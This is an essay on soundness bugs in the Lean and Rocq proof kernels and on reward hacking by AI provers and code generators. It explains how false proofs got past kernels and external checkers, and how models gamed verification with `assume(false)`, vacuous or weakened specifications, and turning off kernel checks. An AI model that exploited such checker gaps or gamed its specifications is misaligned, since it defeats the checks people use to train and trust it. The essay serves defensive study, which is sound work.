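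The editor showed check marks beside the theorem. The proof kernel worked correctly, but `native_decide` had given it the compiled program's answer as an axiom. The audit listed that axiom alongside the standard three, so any harness that permits only those three would have rejected the proof. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

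This repair covers only one function, and other replacements may still behave differently from their definitions. A ban on `native_decide` covers all of them but also rejects some legitimate proofs that rely on large computations. Some of these could be rewritten with an explicit proof in place of the computation.

### Honest users and rewarded provers

Defenders mainly reply that honest users don't run into these problems. This is largely true of the two false proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody creates a malformed number by accident during a proof, and few people need a byte from an extremely distant position. Limperg thought in 2023 that the most realistic danger was academic fraud. In the January thread, Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why anyone besides AI companies should care, and was more worried that opening someone else's Lean file can run harmful code on the reader's computer.

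A prover trained on Lean's verdicts can learn to exploit gaps that honest users rarely hit by accident. In Rute's example, a model learns from an error message that its proof satisfied the tactics but failed in the kernel, so it turns off the kernel check. Lean has a debugging option that does this, and Rute thought the habit might be rare enough to go unnoticed.

A prover's chance of finding an exploit depends on the flaw. The `apply?` bug needed only ordinary tactics, so a prover could find it through random attempts. Hanson's file needed several unusual pieces to work together, and a model that gets no reward until all of them are in place would rarely find the combination by chance. But models can now help people search for flaws deliberately. GPT-5.6 helped Trail of Bits find the string flaw, and Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the bug that Lean 4.32.1 fixed. People directed both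 searches, so neither shows that a prover would look for such flaws in training.

There is little evidence that provers already use these routes, but few studies could have detected such use. An axiom audit, for example, can't reveal a theorem that a metaprogram has added without checking. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a proof-checking service from the company Axiom Math, provides a better test. Its fast check compares the statement and audits the axioms but doesn't replay the proof, so it is still vulnerable to the trick that Limperg, one of AXLE's developers, demonstrated in 2023.

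Xin and colleagues ran three checkers on 1,000 requests from the service's real traffic. The median times were 0.97 seconds for the fast check, 10.1 for SafeVerify and 95.7 for comparator. Comparator reached a verdict within ten minutes on 938 requests and agreed with the fast check every time. Both rejected 880 of these, so only the 58 they accepted could have revealed a false pass. If 5% of accepted proofs were false, a sample of 58 would still contain none about one time in 20. The result rules out widespread cheating in this traffic, but not an exploit that a model has only begun to learn.

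Speed is the main reason to accept the weaker check. During training, expensive processors may sit idle until the checker finishes, and Böving guessed that it would need to finish in about a second. Comparator took 20 seconds in the one run Böving reported. Chris Bailey, who wrote an independent checker for Lean, doubted that one tool could suit both training and verifying major results. Voss asked that any faster version have a different name, so that nobody would think a proof it accepted had passed comparator.

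A training team doesn't have to run comparator on every proof, though. Only passing proofs earn a reward, and about 6% passed in the AXLE sample. A fast check could reject the rest, cutting comparator's work by about 94% if passing proofs take about as long to check as others. That may still be too slow to do before every reward, in which case the team could recheck a random sample of passes and stop training when comparator rejects one, before rewards have reinforced the exploit much.

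## False proofs accepted by the Rocq and Lean kernels

Most of the exploits so far bypassed Lean's proof kernel or changed the statement it had to check. Hanson's malformed number reached the kernel, but as corrupted data. In 2026, people working with AI models found a more basic kind of fault. The kernels of Rocq and Lean accepted proofs of False because their proof-checking code had gaps.

*Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper by Mario Carneiro, describes Lean as the younger relative of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Carneiro attributes Rocq's recurring soundness bugs to the many features that interact inside its kernel. Lean's designers tried to avoid such bugs by building their kernel from simpler parts, and they also pointed to external checkers, separate programs that can recheck the same proofs. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history.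 Carneiro also proved that Lean's logic is consistent if a strengthened version of ordinary set theory is. That theorem covers the logic but not the kernel, a C++ program that may implement the logic incorrectly.

### A 72-hour search in March

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and tips from experts to look for proofs of False in proof kernels. In about 72 hours, the search produced seven for Rocq and none for Lean's official kernel. It also produced two for nanoda and one for lean4lean, which are external checkers for Lean.

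The experts' tips were not equal across the systems, so seven for Rocq against zero for Lean is not a fair comparison. The search also missed a Lean bug that surfaced in July. The security record for that bug, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), lists every stable version of Lean before 4.32.2 as affected, so the bug was already in the official kernel in March. The failed search shows only that Lean's remaining bugs were hard for that model to find with those tips in that time.

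Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that small, independent proof kernels would stop attacks like these. A small kernel has less code that could contain a bug, and a false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel should fail in another written by someone else. The March results were consistent with this, since the official kernel accepted none of the false proofs.

A second checker gives more protection the more independent it is of the first. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda as a new implementation in Rust. Carneiro (2023) announced his checker, lean4lean, on the Lean chat server in *Lean4Lean*, describing it as a direct port of the official C++ code into Lean. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore warns that lean4lean probably shares some bugs with the original and is "not really an independent implementation".

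### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's official kernel held up until July, when Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug involving free variables, which are temporary names for things assumed partway through a proof, as in "let x be a number". A finished declaration must not contain any, because outside the proof nothing determines what x is. According to The Lean Language Reference, the kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. Lean 4.32.1 fixed the bug on 22 July. Comparator was not vulnerable to it.

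Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`.

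The disproof was false. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes de Moura's account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of False and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and the team released Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

This bug was more serious than Hulin's because it worked even against comparator, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. According to VulnCheck, the false proof shows none of the usual warning signs. It doesn't turn off the kernel's checks, alter an `.olean` file or misuse memory, and an axiom audit finds no axioms. The metaprogram passes its declarations to the kernel in the normal way, and the kernel accepts them.

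### How an argument escaped the type checker

The fault was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which are types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their values. Each way of building a value is a constructor. This simplified example has the same structure as the exploit:

```
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (b : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Tagged α b

inductive E where
  | leaf : E
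  | node : Tagged E 5 → E
```

`Tagged` has two parameters, a type α and a number b. Its constructor `mk` stores a value of type α but does not store b, so b is a phantom parameter, meaning that it appears in the type's name but not in its contents. `E` is a nested inductive type because its constructor `node` takes an argument whose type contains `E` inside another inductive type, `Tagged E 5`.

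A badly formed inductive type can lead to a contradiction, so the kernel has to check each definition. It handles nested types by first rewriting them:

1. It makes an auxiliary copy of `Tagged` just for `E`, with a constructor that stores a value of type `E`.
2. It replaces `Tagged E 5` in the definition of `E` with this copy.
3. It type-checks the rewritten definition.

The first step discards the number 5 because the copy doesn't use it. This is harmless when the argument is a number, but the kernel didn't check the argument before discarding it, so a meaningless expression could take its place. A user can't write such a definition in ordinary Lean code, because Lean's elaborator checks the argument first. But a metaprogram can skip the elaborator and send the definition straight to the kernel.

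The unchecked argument in Kumar's file contained a faulty projection. A projection reads one field of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the file applied a projection for one structure, C, to a value of an unrelated structure, W. A field of W then passes as having the type that C prescribes. A proof in Lean is an object whose type is the proposition it proves, so an object with the wrong type can pass for a proof of something false.

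The file also contained padding chosen to give two different expressions the same hash, a short fingerprint that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly. According to VulnCheck, the matching hashes only made the flaw reachable and did not cause it. As with Hanson's file, the exploit required so many details to be right at once that a prover would be unlikely to find it by chance.

The repair only makes the kernel type-check the arguments that it used to discard. VulnCheck's record also attributes the bug to the kernel not comparing the structure named in a projection with the value it is applied to. But the type checker must already have been able to reject such a mismatch, because the repair added no separate comparison.

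### How the same file passed nanoda

nanoda had no such blind spot and did check the argument. But a version from about a week earlier had a different bug: it didn't verify the structure named in a projection. The official kernel would have rejected the faulty projection but never examined it, while the older nanoda examined it and found nothing wrong.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's current version no longer had it when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. The two bugs were unrelated, but they came to light within about a week of each other, and one file exploited both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

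The timing might be a coincidence, but according to the postmortem, the proof was constructed so that the expression the official kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda accepted. It is still unclear how the model knew about the nanoda bug. If it had read Chen's report, a public bug report supplied half of the attack, and anyone who had installed the latest nanoda was safe. If it discovered the bug on its own, the defenders were lucky that Chen had found it too. A record of what the model read while working would show which of these happened.

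### Six more soundness fixes and one in doubt

Kumar's file led to a closer review of the kernel. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, includes twelve changes listed under kernel soundness. The Lean Language Reference classes five of them as fixes for soundness bugs or issues, including the two from July, and a sixth as a possible one. Only Kumar's bug and one involving universe levels could get past comparator, and running nanoda as well would have guarded against both.

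Universe levels matter here because Lean treats propositions differently from data. It counts any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. This rule is safe only if data cannot be read out of a proof. If one proof of a proposition contained `true` and another contained `false`, reading out their contents would give `true = false`, a contradiction, because the two proofs are equal. The kernel must therefore recognize every proposition and prevent data from being extracted from its proofs.

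Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"* describes a way to hide a proposition from this safeguard. Propositions have universe level 0, and the test gives a type the level `imax 1 0`, which evaluates to 0. A kernel that checks for a literal 0 without evaluating the expression treats the type as ordinary data and allows the extraction.

Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more bugs that allowed proofs of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) states that each needs deliberately constructed input and that ordinary source code would not trigger them.

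One bug was in a cache, which stores results so that the kernel doesn't have to repeat work. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never reports a false equality, but it can miss a true one, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. The cache put all three in one group, so the kernel could then accept that A equals C. The result depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier.

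The flaw is harmful because the kernel can give opposite answers to the same question, even though A and C really are equal if the other two answers are right. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* arranges the hashes so that the kernel gives one answer when working out the type of a recursor, the rule for defining functions and proofs by recursion, and the opposite answer when working out how the recursor computes. The type then calls for a function of four arguments, but the computation supplies only three, leaving out the induction hypothesis. This mismatch eventually produces a "proposition" with two distinguishable proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes a second exploit that an OpenAI agent built from the same flaw. It makes a type look like a proposition in one place and like data in another.

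Another flaw was in the function that decides whether something is a proposition. Sometimes the kernel can't simplify an expression far enough to determine this. It should then reject the proof, but the function returned "no" and the kernel allowed data to be extracted.

The last flaw was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for the official kernel and every program written in Lean. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow the 32-bit count, causing the runtime to free an object still in use. Selsam's models extended this into a proof of False that did not depend on any error in the kernel's logic.

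### What a second checker multiplies

The usual argument for a second checker is that two checkers are unlikely to accept the same faulty proof. If each wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million.

This is sound for accidental mistakes. Somebody who makes an error in a proof has no idea where the checkers are weak, so an error that happens to fall into both gaps is extremely rare. A searcher, by contrast, can look for a flaw in each checker separately and then combine them. Suppose an attempt has probability q of exposing a usable flaw in a given checker. After n attempts on each of two checkers, the chance of having found a flaw in both is

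(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)².

If each attempt on a checker has a 0.001 chance of finding a flaw, a searcher who makes 5,000 attempts on each of two checkers has a 98.7% chance of finding flaws in both. If the searcher had to hit both flaws in a single attempt, the same 10,000 attempts would have only about a 1% chance of success. Both calculations assume the checkers are independent, but the first multiplies the chances of finding a flaw in each checker over the whole search, and those chances approach 1 as the search gets longer.

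The formula doesn't account for the fact that an attacker can't always combine two flaws. Every checker examines the whole file, so an expression that exploits nanoda's flaw must also get past the official kernel, and vice versa. Kumar's bug was unusually convenient because the official kernel ignored the argument, so an attacker could choose any argument that exploited the other checker. The Lean Language Reference makes the same point about the "nature of this bug". An attacker has much less freedom when a flaw makes a checker give a wrong answer to one particular question. For example, nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality cache, and an attacker would have had to find a nanoda bug that worked on exactly those files.

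An attacker may also need only one flaw, if the checkers share it. This happened with the faulty test for propositions, since nanoda accepted Selsam's false proof as well. The four flaws for which the effect on other checkers is known give a mixed picture:

| Flaw in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom argument | Did not share it, but an older version accepted Kumar's file through another bug | Shared it |
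| Equality cache | Rejects both exploits | Current version rejects both exploits |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not share it |
| Reference-count overflow | Unaffected | Runs on the affected runtime |

An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped three of the four attacks. That is a large benefit from one extra program, though far less than the factor of 1,000 in the textbook calculation. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the attackers had mostly targeted only the official kernel. An attacker who knew that a harness also ran nanoda would look for flaws in both checkers.

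The table also shows that shared code does not reliably predict shared bugs. As expected of a port, lean4lean inherited the phantom-argument flaw, but seems to have avoided the proposition flaw that affected the separately written nanoda. Running both checkers alongside the official kernel would probably have stopped all four attacks.

Separate proof checkers can end up sharing a mistake because they have to agree on what counts as a correct proof. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, noted that external checkers had no clear specification to follow apart from the official kernel's behavior. In the same thread, Hanson pointed out that nanoda accepted a declaration labeled as a theorem even if its type was not a proposition. This cannot be used to prove False, but Breitner preferred the checkers to agree, and Bailey added the missing check. Such changes make the checkers more compatible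 and, over time, more alike. It is unknown whether nanoda acquired the proposition flaw in this way.

### Quick fixes and repeated checking

The Lean developers' most immediate response to these bugs is to fix them quickly, and an hour from report to fix is fast for any software. However, a higher version number doesn't guarantee that a release includes the fix. VulnCheck lists 4.33.0-rc1, a test release numbered higher than 4.32.2, as still affected.

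Lean keeps proof terms, so anyone can use a repaired kernel to recheck proofs that the old one accepted. This is practical even for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site for Lean checkers, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel checks Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, and nanoda takes 16. Both accept all of it, so neither detects any false theorem that the flaws from the summer might have let into the library.

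Rechecking helps less in training, because a false proof that earned a reward has already changed the prover. A team could restart from an earlier copy of the prover, but only if it had stored the proofs and noticed the problem.

The other drawback of relying on several checkers is that people need to keep all of them up to date. Automatic updates would have fixed the bug that Kumar's file exploited, but one Hacker News commenter worried about a plan to follow nanoda's updates daily. The commenter expected AI models to try to tamper with the checker's distribution, and thought such attempts would become much more common than soundness bugs. Downloading one version and verifying it by hand avoids that risk, but that version may lack later bug fixes.

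### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner opened the Arena in January 2026. It runs each checker on a collection of valid and invalid exported proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. By late February it had five checkers. Breitner considered three of them serious, complete implementations: the official kernel and two external checkers, nanoda and lean4lean. Writing the tests had already exposed faults in both external checkers.

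The number of entries in the Lean Kernel Arena then grew quickly. In late November it listed 36, including some written in COBOL and the typesetting system TeX, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. Nine entries accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six.

Not all 36 entries are independent. Several are versions of the same program, such as `kefir` and `kefir-wasm`, and others may have borrowed code or ideas. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, for instance, describes an experimental checker that started as a copy of nanoda and skips some comparisons to save time. An error in the copied code would appear in both checkers.

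A perfect score also can't show how many unknown bugs remain, because many of the tests come from bugs that people have already found. Kumar's file is now one of these tests. The suite is useful for catching old mistakes that return or appear in new checkers, whose developers tend to repeat them. The tests improve as people attack the checkers, sometimes with AI. For example, Anthony Wang used Harmonic's Aristotle to find the false proof in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "large-elim-param"*, which works against a checker that wrongly assumes an unspecified universe level can't be 0. The proof again relies on proof irrelevance. The test defines a type with two values that becomes a proposition at level 0, which makes the two values equal.

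The Arena includes 30 further tests for which it sets no correct answer. They cover corner cases that matter little in practice, and the checkers disagree on many of them. For example, the official kernel rejects one file involving nested types, while nanoda accepts it. These disagreements result directly from the missing specification. None is known to lead to a proof of False, but an attacker could use these tests to find places where two checkers follow different rules.

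Adding checkers also increases false alarms. One of the large valid tests is a proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. Of the 36 entries, 27 accept it, eight decline it, crash or run out of time, and only lean4lean rejects it. People can reasonably assume from this split that lean4lean is at fault. If there were only two checkers and one rejected the proof, an important result would be in doubt until an expert had traced the cause. Requiring unanimity would mean rejecting this valid proof. Majority voting would have let Selsam's false proof through, because the official kernel and nanoda accepted it and would have outvoted lean4lean, which would probably have rejected it.

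### Smaller kernels

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz affair by questioning the design of Lean and Rocq. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he says he doesn't wish to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and another might turn up tomorrow. He objects that the kernels of Lean and Rocq contain so much that could be elsewhere.

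HOL Light takes the alternative approach, with a kernel that is about 500 lines in a single file, according to a commenter on Hacker News. The kernel provides a handful of functions, one for each basic rule of inference, and the programming language prevents any other code from creating a theorem. When a user defines an inductive type, a program outside the kernel builds the type from simpler ingredients and proves that it behaves as it should, using the kernel's functions for every step. A bug in that program can make the construction fail or produce the wrong type, but it can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, so a missing check there made it possible to prove False.

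In return, the Lean and Rocq kernels can evaluate recursive functions directly, so a proof can rely on a long calculation without writing out each step. HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation, and anything more has to be built from small inferences. Lean and Rocq also keep proofs as objects. Paulson, quoted by one commenter, observes that only systems of this kind seem to need everything in the kernel. Nanoda and the other external checkers recheck these proof objects, so the objects are also part of Lean's defence. Some commenters defended the tradeoff as what users of these systems want, while another thought it outdated now that writing formal proofs has become so fast.

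The summer's flaws partly support Paulson. HOL Light's kernel has no built-in code for nested inductive types and no proof objects from which to extract data, so the phantom-argument and proposition flaws have no counterpart there. But the reference-count overflow could happen in a kernel of any size, because every kernel depends on the language that runs it. Lean also depends on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, and Lean 4.34.0 had to require a newer version of it because bugs in older versions could produce unsound results. A smaller kernel with a different logic would not help Lean's existing users unless somebody rebuilt Mathlib on it.

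### Verified kernels

Another approach is to keep the kernel's features and prove its code correct. This is the long-term aim of lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean so that Lean could be used to prove that whatever the checker accepts follows from Lean's rules. POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, reports that Carneiro has verified large parts of the type checker but that some questions about the underlying theory are still open.

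A finished proof of this kind should expose a fault like the missing check on phantom arguments, since the theorem would be false for code that skips the check. But lean4lean had that flaw in July, so the completed verification can't yet have covered nested inductive types, which are among the hardest parts of the kernel to verify. Carneiro remarked in 2023 that even Lean's elaborator, a much more complex program, lacked some of the kernel's tricks for checking these types.

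A complete verification of lean4lean would still have two weak points. Lean itself checks the proof, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle hide a mistake in it, though rechecking with nanoda makes this less likely. The theorem also assumes that Lean's runtime, on which lean4lean runs, is correct. A proof about the checker's logic therefore doesn't rule out Selsam's overflow attack, which works below the level of that logic.

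### Running out of bugs, or finding them faster

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 14 September 2026, not counting the possible one. Three of those fixes came in the 13 days after they repaired the Collatz bug. At least some of the bugs were old, so the run of discoveries is due more to better searching than to a decline in the kernel's code. The Collatz flaw goes back to the first version of Lean 4, and the Arena's tests show that the equality cache was already exploitable in version 4.28.0.

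The eight bugs discovered in eight weeks don't show how many remain, because nobody has published a measure of how hard people searched. There could have been ten bugs to begin with or a hundred. The official kernel's perfect score in November doesn't show how many remain either, since developers fix the kernel whenever a new test exposes a fault. Better searching could plausibly leave few bugs, because a kernel is small, each fix removes a bug permanently, and the hardening changes remove others that nobody has found yet.

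Overlap between searches would be more informative. If two teams search the same version independently, and the first finds n₁ bugs, the second n₂, and m of these are the same, then a standard estimate of the total is

n₁ · n₂ / m.

If one team finds six bugs and another finds five, with three in common, the estimated total is ten. The teams have found eight between them, so about two remain. If they have none in common, many bugs probably remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from the number of tagged fish they catch again. The method assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, which is certainly wrong, and two teams with similar models will find the same easy ones. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The nanoda projection bug may be one such overlap, if Kumar's model found it without help from Chen's report.

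A second test would use an old version of Lean, such as 4.28.0, which contains several bugs that are now well understood. Researchers could give a model from before those bugs became public a fixed budget, such as the 72 hours of Stérin's search, with the same tips for every system, and count how many of the known bugs it finds. If the same search then found nothing in the current version, that would be good evidence that few bugs of that kind are left if it had found most of the known ones, but almost no evidence if it had missed most of them, as Stérin's search evidently missed the Collatz flaw in March.

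## Verified programs with bugs outside the proof

Even a proof kernel with no bugs certifies only the theorem it receives. For software, that theorem usually covers one property of one part of a program, while users run the whole program, which also depends on a compiler and a runtime. For example, lean-zip is a compression library with a correctness proof in Lean. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, found two faults in lean-zip that did not contradict any of its theorems.

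### What the lean-zip proofs cover

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, explains that Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO ran the project as an experiment with Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. Claude wrote the code, ran zlib's existing tests on it and proved theorems about it. De Moura describes the human guidance as minimal, though *Why Lean?* (2026), an outside case study, credits the human expert with deciding what to prove. It counts about 660 AI sessions over two months. The decompressor took four sessions to write and 25 to prove correct.

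The main theorem is a round trip. For every string of bytes shorter than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

De Moura says the size limit is left over from the proof and that a human engineer would probably remove it. *Why Lean?* calls it a deliberate guard against zip bombs, small files that expand until they fill a computer's memory. A later version of the theorem supports the second account. In that version, the decompressor takes a maximum output size as an argument, and the theorem requires only that the data be smaller than this maximum.

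The round-trip theorem alone is far from a full description of a compression library. It covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor has produced, not damaged or hostile ones. It also doesn't require compression, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. zlib's tests would catch that, and Claude also proved theorems about individual parts of the format, such as its codes and checksums.

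### Two faults from one number

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Gopinathan tested the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't give up early because it knew the code was verified. The agent, also Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105.8 million executions.

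Both faults involve the number in a ZIP archive's header that gives the compressed size of a file inside it. lean-zip's archive parser tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could therefore crash the program, which is a denial of service. The `unzip` program avoids this by checking the size first. No theorem covered the archive parser, so the bug violated no specification.

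The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted computing base. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but it did the addition in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If the header gave the largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then allowed a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space. Such a heap overflow overwrites neighboring memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

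According to Lean's release notes (2026), version 4.29.1 fixed the overflow on 14 April and added checks to similar calculations. An impossible request now causes an out-of-memory error. This protects memory, but lean-zip's parser still needed to check sizes to reject such an archive properly.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the code compiled from lean-zip itself. Gopinathan calls this the remarkable result, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it seems. Fuzzing of this kind mainly detects crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system prevents most memory errors with or without a proof of a round-trip theorem. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the result to the type system. Fuzzing an unverified compression library written in Lean would show how much the proofs had added.

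### The headline

In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), a commenter called ctmnt objected that the title was odd because Gopinathan had found no errors in the proved code. The commenter is right about the proof. Lean had not accepted a false theorem, though a reader could easily take the title to mean that it had.

But the archive parser is part of lean-zip, so a user whose program crashes on a hostile file has met a bug, even if the proof doesn't cover the parser. The first half of the title is weaker, because Lean had proved theorems about compression and decompression, not that "this program" was correct. That exaggeration began with lean-zip's promoters. In a talk on 30 March, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), de Moura had advertised the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Possible inputs include hostile archives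 and files larger than 1 GiB, so the title is a fair answer to his claim, though it describes the proof poorly.

### When a model writes the specification too

A model that writes the program, the specification and the proof can make its task easier by weakening the specification. De Moura also claims in the essay that "a proof cannot be gamed", because it covers all inputs, but this holds only while somebody else controls the specification.

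Much of the research on this uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, or Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust. Each piece of code has a contract. Lines marked `requires` give the precondition, which the inputs must meet, and lines marked `ensures` give the postcondition, which the result must meet. An automated solver then tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract. Here is a sorting program in Dafny:

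```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no element of the output b be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no elements to be out of order, so the proof succeeds.

The missing line is `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires each value to occur equally often in both lists. If the specification only added that b must be as long as a, a list of zeros would pass. If it also required every element of b to occur in a, 1, 1, 1 would still pass as a sorted version of 3, 1, 2. Hillel Wayne's newsletter, Computer Things, has a shorter example of the same problem, a "provably correct" `inc` function that subtracts 1.

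A model can also leave the postcondition unchanged and add `requires false`. No input meets this precondition, so any code satisfies the contract vacuously. Adding `assume false` inside the program has the same effect, because the verifier accepts the contradiction without proof and can prove anything from it. Programmers use `assume` to postpone part of a proof, as Lean users do with `sorry`.

### How often verified code misses the task

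*AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus and learns from its accepted translations. A critique step normally removes suspicious translations. In a trial on 100 programs without this step, the system seemed to translate a large share of them, mainly because it had learned to write `assume(false)`.

A harness can block that trick by rejecting `assume` and keeping the specification out of the model's reach. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) did both in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave models thousands of ready-made specifications and asked for code and proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The team then read five successful solutions for each language and source of problems. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had badly translated specifications. These rates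 are rough, since the sample contained at most 125 solutions and gave small sources the same weight as large ones. In these cases, the models had met the specifications they received without cheating.

Training can teach a model to exploit weak contracts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model on Dafny tasks with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, so between 53% and 58% of the answers verified after training. The harness compared the contracts before and after and gave no reward if the model had weakened one, but some contracts were already weak. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least 0, and the model learned to return 0.

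Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification contained a helper function that computed the answer. The model called the helper. Tan classes both this and the cowbell case as specification hacking, but the cowbell program is wrong, while the farm program is correct and only fails to show that the model could have devised the calculation. Leaked answers matter for a benchmark of programming skill, but not for someone who just wants working software. *CLEVER* (2025), a Lean benchmark, tries to prevent them by writing specifications that a computer can't run as programs, which *WybeCoder* (2026) considers an incomplete remedy.

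Tan found these patterns by reading the answers to only five validation problems, so nobody knows what share of the gain they explain. Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to select tasks with faithful specifications and trained again. The held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. The selection also removed easy tasks and drew on more sources, so the difference from 0.581 doesn't measure the effect of hacking either.

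*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between passing verification and being proved correct. It reproduces an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and converts it to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of 164 simple tasks, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked, for example, that they would finish running, but not that their answers were right in general.

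The earlier method's prompt included an example without a postcondition, and the model copied its form rather than inventing an exploit. Most of the programs were also correct, since 92.6% passed the basic tests, but calling them "verified" added little to what the tests had established. Vempaty and colleagues emphasize that only 1.9% of accepted programs had a postcondition tied to a separate specification file. That figure reflects where postconditions were written as much as their quality, because a good postcondition written directly in the program doesn't count.

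Their own system requires such a postcondition for every component. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (15%) failed on another. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the conversion to Rust, and errors in the tests. Only 535 of the 1,316 programs that passed in the second set also passed a fuller evaluation that tested their specifications, so a correct program can have a specification that would also accept an incorrect one.

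### Testing a specification

The crudest defence is a list of forbidden contracts. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for `ensures true`, `requires false` or any `assume`. Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies can receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails to verify. But the list would not exclude the cowbell contract, which looks like a real requirement.

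Running examples through the specification works better. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 189 Lean tasks, includes correct results that a specification must accept and wrong ones that it must reject. A specification for the sorting program, for example, should accept 1, 2, 3 as the answer to 3, 1, 2 and reject the empty list. A typical task has five correct results and 12 wrong ones, which the team made by altering the correct ones. OpenAI's o3, which did best in 2025, wrote a specification that was neither too strict nor too loose for 52.3% of tasks.

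Dafny can do a similar check without running the code. When one method calls another, the verifier can use only what the called method's postcondition guarantees. If a test asserts that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, the verifier can't prove it from a weak postcondition, even if the code is correct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applied such assertions to 110 programs with specifications written by Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, the verifier accepted the code with each of three postconditions, one too weak, one too strong and one correct, and the tests exposed the two faulty ones. The model eventually solved all but two of the programs.

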